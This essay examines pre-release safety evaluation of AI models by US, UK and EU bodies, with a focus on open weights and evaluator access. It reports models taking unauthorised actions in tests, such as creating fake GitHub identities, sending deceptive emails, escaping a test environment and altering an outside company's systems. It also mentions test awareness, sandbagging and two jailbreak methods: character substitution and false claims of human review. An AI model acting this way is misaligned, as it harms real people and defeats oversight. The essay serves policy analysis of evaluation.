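Outside researchers could examine the internals of Muse Spark Open only after Meta had published it. Government institutes sometimes get access to a model before release, under agreements with its developer. In the United States, the institute that does this is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

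### What developers give the two institutes

MeriTalk reports that the American institute, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the current administration's policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

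According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), agreements of this kind give CAISI privileged access to models before and after deployment, and CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that CAISI can try to jailbreak the model. In the May announcement, NIST adds that developers frequently supply versions with "reduced or removed safeguards" and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

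"Removed safeguards" could describe an API with its filters off or a helpful-only version of the model. Trained refusals, which remain when only the filters are off, can lower test scores, as they did with gpt-oss. NIST mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning in the announcement or the presentation. A classified test may require a copy of the model on government-approved machines, but testers might still only be able to send it prompts. Some developers may have privately given CAISI more access, but the public terms don't entitle it to more.

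The agreements suit closed models, because the developer can act on what CAISI finds. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past safety mechanisms by substituting characters or by claiming that a human had reviewed the request. Anthropic then fixed both flaws. The developer of an open-weight model could make the same fixes before publishing, but can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

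CAISI also has no permanent legal standing. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and points out that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. He wants Congress to make testing mandatory and give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

The UK AISI has tested closed models with the providers' cyber classifiers turned off, though not helpful-only variants. One such series of tests went wrong in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access, and that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced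 the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building network controls and live monitoring.

The institute didn't need the weights to find this, but if the models had behaved well in the same tests, that would have been much weaker evidence about what someone could make them do after fine-tuning.

Staff at the UK institute know how to test models more thoroughly. They helped run the auditing game for sandbagging, which included fine-tuning versions of Llama, whose weights anyone can download. When the institute tests closed models, lack of access may limit it more than lack of expertise.

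### Testing DeepSeek after publication

CAISI has more freedom with models that are already public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using vendors' APIs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It can have done this only for the open-weight models, since outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

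Because CAISI ran its own copy, it didn't have to show DeepSeek its private questions. It also knew that it was testing the same weights as everyone else, and it could distinguish the effects of the weights from those of DeepSeek's service. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused this, because CAISI tested a downloaded copy.

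CAISI also found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. That difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less to whether publishing weights is safe, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

CAISI described its method more fully when it tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It ran the weights on rented Nvidia processors in the cloud, with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check for errors in its set-up, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. This simple precaution helps catch cases where a tester runs the right weights badly, which is the opposite of the Llama 4 problem.

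The table gives some of the scores, as percentages, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also not public, though some outsiders may have seen them.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
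| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the well-known science questions but fell well behind it on the private tests. A developer who can read an evaluator's questions could, in principle, train on them, so an evaluator has a good reason to keep private tests off the developer's servers.

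To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by more than 12, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

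This scale helps CAISI track competition between countries, which is one of its tasks, but it is less useful for judging a release. It weights hacking, software engineering, science, puzzles and mathematics equally, so a model with a low overall score could still be dangerous in one of them. The UK AISI tested only hacking and found that V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on short tasks, a smaller lag than the eight months CAISI found.

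CAISI had the full weights and reports no fine-tuning. It used a standard agent and limited each hacking challenge to one million tokens, weighted by type. A tester with a stable API could have done nearly the same, apart from choosing the machine. Having the weights therefore doesn't by itself narrow the elicitation gap.

The results also came too late to affect the releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, five weeks before NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* appeared on 12 December. CAISI found that the model had advanced the open-weight frontier. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5 percent, against 42.2 percent for gpt-oss and 36.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. That comparison would have been useful for assessing the marginal risk of the release before the weights were published.

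CAISI has tested American closed models before release, but it has tested Chinese open-weight models mostly after release, when nobody could change or withdraw them. The joint test of Kimi K3, published four days before the weights, was a partial exception.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that offers developers a more formal review. The order instructs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

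Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. By its terms, the order does not create a mandatory licence for publishing models, and it does not distinguish between open and closed ones.

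That distinction comes from the framework officials wrote to carry out the order and presented to selected companies on 4 August. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026) in Fortune reported that day. The public knows its contents only through unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

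According to those people, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models, and one clause says that nothing in the framework restricts them after release. Nolan heard a similar account from her own sources.

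Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would reduce the risk of testing a checkpoint that differs from the final one. Thirty days is longer than outsiders had with Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro before their weights came out. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Those conditions would allow deep testing, but none of the reports mentions whether officials may fine-tune a model.

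A government can still act against a hosted model if it objects to what it finds. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a jailbreak. Sexton, who describes the episode, criticises the decision as arbitrary, and the administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The directive worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. A similar directive against published weights could stop official downloads but would not disable copies already downloaded.

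The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't readily tell whether officials have changed its terms since August, including after the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September.

### Should open models be exempt?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They were responding to hints from officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones. Their case rests largely on competition. A start-up can adapt an open model to a specialised use and run it on any hardware it likes, without depending on a handful of large developers. With an exemption, companies that are trying to catch up also avoid the cost and delay of a review.

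Another argument for open models is that they help with defence. A hospital or a small software company can use one to look for flaws in its own systems without sending private code to anyone. Moonshot made this point about older, neglected software when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a review delayed an open model by a month, these defenders would have to wait that much longer to use it.

Not all open-model companies welcome the exemption. Some told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Others didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. An optional review might be more valuable to these companies than an exemption.

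MacCarthy accepts that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he argues that equally risky models need the same review whether or not their developers publish the weights. He points out that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment, much as closed models have done. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had accessed and changed an outside company's systems during a badly configured test. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this plan should not exempt version 1.2 from the tests that would apply to version 1.1.

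MacCarthy's opponents reply that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards that passed the review. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This is true but only partly answers the objection, since the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts. A better answer is that the review could test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. CAISI often does this with closed models, and the result would be more relevant to an open one.

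Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy thinks reviewers need the power to ban a model that fails. Critics answer that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because copies spread around the world within minutes. He replies that most people would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can apply to both.

That reply is stronger for larger models. Many users would have to rent processors to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them. The smaller gpt-oss can run on a home computer, without a cloud company. Foreign clouds are also beyond American control, which is why MacCarthy wants cooperation with China. Reviewing an American developer's model before publication avoids most of these difficulties, because only the developer has to comply at that point.

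### Hosted first, open later

If the reports are accurate, the framework sorts models into closed and open, but Muse Spark 1.2 was first closed and then open. Meta launched it as a hosted model on 5 August, the day after the White House meeting, and published the weights of a further-trained version in October. None of the reports explains how the framework would treat such a model.

Officials could classify a model by its status on the day of its hosted launch. They would then review it as a closed model, perhaps taking the developer's filters and monitoring into account, and publishing the weights later would not trigger a second review. If officials instead relied on the developer's plans, a company could avoid review by announcing that it would eventually publish the weights, then keep the model hosted for months or decide not to publish them.

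Neither country's approach requires anyone to measure what fine-tuning adds to a model's capabilities before the weights are released. Officials might reasonably raise no objection to a hosted launch, and their review would then end before anyone checked whether fine-tuning could push the same model past the danger threshold.

The order may allow a better rule. It lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and the reported clause protects open models only after release. A developer that plans to publish weights could therefore offer them for testing beforehand, if officials agreed to take them. The officials would need to judge the model by the widest access the developer plans to give.

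### NIST's guidance on evidence

NIST had already drafted voluntary guidelines along these lines in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, which CAISI's predecessor wrote. The second draft came out in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the revision was meant to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models and to emphasise marginal risk.

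In the draft, NIST recommends offering a model through an API before publishing its weights, as a way to learn about its effects. It warns that once the weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing them are "severely limited". It doesn't treat the API period as sufficient evidence, though. Several of its other recommendations would require more:

- Evaluators should get the best performance they can from the model, by adjusting prompts, building software around it, fine-tuning it or other means.
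- If an attacker could bring more effort or resources than the evaluators did, they should allow for that gap when they interpret the results.
- Testers of safeguards should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the model's code and parameters.
- Developers should consider a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep learning after release, and a larger one where the harm is more severe or less certain.

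In the notation used earlier, NIST asks developers to estimate *g*, the elicitation gap, and to keep *s* + *g* below *T*. It also asks them to record the level of access in each deployment and the risks that come with it. Under that approach, a hosted launch and a later release of the weights are separate deployments, and the developer has to assess both. This would settle the question about Muse Spark 1.2 that the August framework apparently leaves open.

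NIST's draft doesn't specify how much fine-tuning is enough, how large the margin should be or what score should stop a release. It suggests that developers start with cheap automated tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. For open weights, stopping after the cheap tests is safe only if the model scores far below the threshold and the low score isn't due to refusals, as gpt-oss's zero on biology questions was.

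NIST never finalized AI 800-1, as far as public records show. It wrote the document partly to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. The second draft had appeared less than a week earlier. Comments closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the document as in consultation in December. NIST did not include AI 800-1 when it presented its AI guidelines in March 2026.

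The presentation included AI 800-2, a draft on how to run automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI published the draft in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and has not announced a final version.

Good benchmark practice would have helped in several of the cases described so far. Moonshot's internal exploit test, for example, appeared to have too few tasks to measure the effect of filtering with confidence. But NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, and presents them as especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

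## European Union rules and the access given to outside evaluators

The European Union has binding rules on how officials and outside testers may examine a model. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

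### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

The Act now lets the Commission demand access to models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance, if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools,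 including source code". The request must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out rules for applying Article 92. It lists model weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention, along with the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would record the tests. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but an evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the model.

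The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If a provider plans to publish a model's weights, the Commission would have a strong case for requesting them, because without them it can't fully test what the model could do after fine-tuning.

Timing is a bigger problem because Article 92 doesn't require an evaluation before each release, and before testing a model the AI Office would have to establish its grounds, consult the board and set a deadline. Moonshot left only 12 days between launching Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. The Commission can act faster if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. It can then keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, and could in principle use this power to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a hosted model.

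Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". These powers, the Commission's strongest, would achieve less once a model's weights were published, because a recall would not reach the copies people had already downloaded.

The Commission may also have trouble finding evaluators. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against conflicts of interest, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, because they often work under agreements with developers.

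So far the Commission has only asked for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and that another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The AI Office can conduct an Article 92 evaluation if the answers are insufficient, but none appears to have been announced.

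### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act leaves open how thorough a developer's own evaluations must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that applies to models with systemic risk.

Developers that sign this chapter must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model or missing sandbagging. The chapter lists fine-tuning among the suitable methods, along with prompting, tools, agent software and more computation. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios, which means testing with the methods in *M(b)*, in the notation used earlier. So a developer that expects a professional team to fine-tune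 its published weights can't meet the requirement by prompting the model through an API.

However, the developer writes those risk scenarios. If it considers only an amateur working alone, it can justify a much weaker test. This would be a mistake for open weights, because amateurs can use what professional teams share.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. These correspond closely to the elicitation gap, *g*, and its growth after release. Like NIST's draft guidance, the chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

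Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. The chapter says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

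Evaluators also need enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. This weakens one reason for keeping private tests off a developer's servers, although evaluators still have to trust the developer to comply.

After launch, signatories must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the weights. It normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had less freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI had to approve what METR wrote about it.

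The AI Office may receive evaluation results too late to affect a release. Signatories must send it a report on the model by the time they put the model on the market, but the office can let them send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, they send an interim report, which must explain why they consider the risk acceptable but need not include the evaluation results. People could therefore download the weights for three weeks before officials see those results.

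### When a hosted model becomes downloadable

The chapter's treatment of staged release is more helpful, though it leaves an important question open. The chapter requires safeguards robust enough for how the developer distributes the model, including against fine-tuning attacks, and lists initially keeping the weights private as a possible safeguard. Publishing the weights later removes that safeguard.

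The developer would then probably have to update its report. Signatories must update it when a model's capabilities or "affordances" change materially, and the chapter lists release strategy among the affordances and other sources of risk. They must also name foreseeable conditions that would undermine their original case for safety. If that case relied on filters and account bans, publishing the weights would be one such condition.

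It is less clear whether the developer has to finish the new assessment before publishing. The chapter sets this deadline when the update results from "a deliberate change to a model" that the developer puts on the market. Meta's further training of Muse Spark would count as such a change. A developer that publishes the same checkpoint could argue that it has changed only the distribution. That argument fits the wording but seems weak, because signatories are to interpret the chapter's terms according to their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An assessment completed after the weights are public does much less to serve that purpose.

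### Relying on evidence from another model

A developer can sometimes skip parts of the evaluation for a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has much less work to do on them.

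The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. It must introduce no new kind of risk scenario and have no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer must allow for measurement error and can disregard small gains in capability only if they don't materially increase the risk.

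A hosted model will usually be a poor reference for its own downloadable version. The two may share the same weights and so get the same benchmark scores, but the download lacks the provider's filters and monitoring. If the hosted model needed those safeguards to be safe, the download can't be assumed to be as safe.

Comparing two open-weight models is more reasonable, but light benchmarks could still mislead. Suppose both models score 45 on a biology test, and fine-tuning adds 5 points to the older model and 20 to the newer one. The newer model would pass the comparison, although an attacker could fine-tune it to score 15 points higher than the older one. This might happen if its developer had suppressed its biology knowledge shortly before release. The developer would have to disclose the suppression as a known difference and test whether fine-tuning reverses it.

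A developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its weights. Unless the reference model predates the Code, it must have been through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. A company therefore can't simply cite a rival's recent open-weight model to claim that its own adds no risk. These requirements are stricter than the marginal-risk argument OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

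The chapter is more lenient about security. The Code doesn't require signatories to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This makes sense if the two models are useful for the same attacks, but a generally weaker model could still be better at one dangerous task.

### Open models and companies that haven't signed

Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt it from the Act's systemic-risk rules. Some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation duties, but Arab 48 notes that this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, reportedly excludes open models.

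An open-weight model can still fall outside the rules because it is too small. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter explain that the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million processor-hours. At 40 percent of an H100's top 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that comes to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

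This is only about a third of the threshold. The estimate is rough, and the Commission can also designate smaller models, but a release that warranted a careful worst-case study might not have triggered the systemic-risk rules automatically. The same experts worried instead that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold, when they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability as well as computation.

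The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed the safety chapter, according to an extract from the Commission's list published on AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories that August. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot were therefore outside the Code when it began. Both later released models through an API before publishing the weights.

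A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate, and the Commission can use Article 92 to check. But the company hasn't promised to match a misuser's methods, give evaluators 20 business days or supply a version without safeguards, so the Commission would have to argue that the Act itself requires these things in that case.

### How much access do outside evaluators need?

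The safety chapter repeatedly calls for "adequate" or "appropriate" access, which leaves room for disagreement. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that outside evaluators need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. Charnock and colleagues draw heavily on it, and Stephen Casper helped write both papers.

Like Che and colleagues, the 2024 paper starts from the problem that nobody can search all of a model's inputs. It also points out that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. White-box tests depend less on finding the right prompt, and the experiments on suppressed biology knowledge are good evidence that such tests can reveal more.

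The evidence is weaker for ordinary models, since most of the biology gain in the gpt-oss study needed no access to the internals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that white-box methods have proved most useful on open models, and that outside evaluators had not tried them on closed ones. More access also does not guarantee a correct result, as the blue team's mistakes in the auditing game showed.

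Charnock and colleagues propose separating three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompting, with helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, subjects included in or left out of training, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
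| AL2, grey-box | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Internal activity, gradients and fine-tuning with any loss function | Detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, which helps a tester search for attacks efficiently. AL3 doesn't require the evaluator to hold a copy of the weights. A provider can offer most of this access through a special API, so "API access" can range from an ordinary customer account to nearly full control.

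Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the Code requires and may suit minor updates or low-risk models. They regard AL2 as the current state of the art, partly because OpenAI had previously let evaluators fine-tune models on their own data. They think AI companies could provide AL2 today.

AL1 is not enough to evaluate a model whose weights will be released. The Code requires external evaluators to follow the same elicitation rules as internal teams, which include matching the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misusers. If those misusers will be able to fine-tune the weights, the evaluators need at least AL2. A developer might propose that its own staff do the fine-tuning while outsiders only prompt the model. That would produce better evidence than prompting alone, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's fine-tuning results, which matter most for open weights.

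Token probabilities, another part of AL2, make some tests more precise. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent chance of choosing the right answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions. If a tester samples one answer per question, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 5 percentage points.

A tester who can read the probability of each answer can average those probabilities and remove this source of error. This is harder to do for long answers or hacking tasks, and it doesn't reduce the elicitation gap.

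In practice, evaluators often get less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and they report that Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their findings rely on public information up to January 2026, so companies may have given more access privately or since then.

Time is a particular problem when a developer releases the weights soon after launching the API. Twenty business days is four weeks, but Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch. The developer could give evaluators access before the public launch, although the model may change before it is finished. A longer hosted period would solve both problems, provided that the developer then published the same checkpoint.

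### Why developers limit access

Developers have reason to be cautious. Someone with white-box access may be able to reconstruct part of a model or help steal its weights, and even token probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. A helpful-only version could help a dishonest evaluator carry out an attack. Fine-tuning data and notes on how to get past safeguards would be dangerous if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

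Charnock and colleagues note that a company needs staff to set up secure access and supervise the tests, and that a long evaluation can delay a release.

Some of these objections are much weaker when the company is about to publish the weights. Publication will reveal the model's architecture and let anyone remove its refusals. The company may still want to protect its training data and methods, which aren't released with the weights.

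The risk of theft before release is a stronger objection than it first appears, because a developer needs the test results to decide whether to publish the weights. If the weights leak during testing, the developer loses that choice, and the loss matters most if the model turns out to be dangerous. This is a good reason to keep the weights secure during the evaluation, but it doesn't justify limiting evaluators to prompts.

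Evaluators could work in a secure room at the company, for example, or use an API that lets them fine-tune the model and examine its internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, background checks, nondisclosure agreements and records of what each evaluator does. Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation even from the machine's owner, may eventually help, but they need to become more efficient and easier to use for large models. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

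Some security measures conflict with an evaluator's independence. Detailed logs help a company detect theft, but they could also reveal the evaluator's private tests. A private evaluator, unlike the Commission, can't order a company to switch off logging, so it has to negotiate which logs the company keeps and who can read them.

### The evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to make these negotiations easier with a standard called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator makes claims about. An evaluator who tests only refusals therefore needs less access than one who estimates the most a model can do. The standard also recommends that developers share the system prompt, information about training, known weaknesses and their own test results.

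Its most useful recommendation for open-weight models is that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. This rule should apply before the weights are public, while the developer can still act on the results. Otherwise, a developer that starts with an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning could publish the weights before evaluators have tested fine-tuned versions of the model.

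Evaluators can also state what their conclusions depend on. OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful when an evaluator can't see those results, but it is another claim that readers can't check. Apollo Research warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in its tests might partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested. A report on an API-only evaluation of a model that will become downloadable should say whether the tester could fine-tune the model, which checkpoint the tester used, and whether filters or refusals affected the score.

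California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't specify what access those evaluators must receive. A developer could disclose that an outside firm tested its model even if the firm only sent prompts through an API for a few days.
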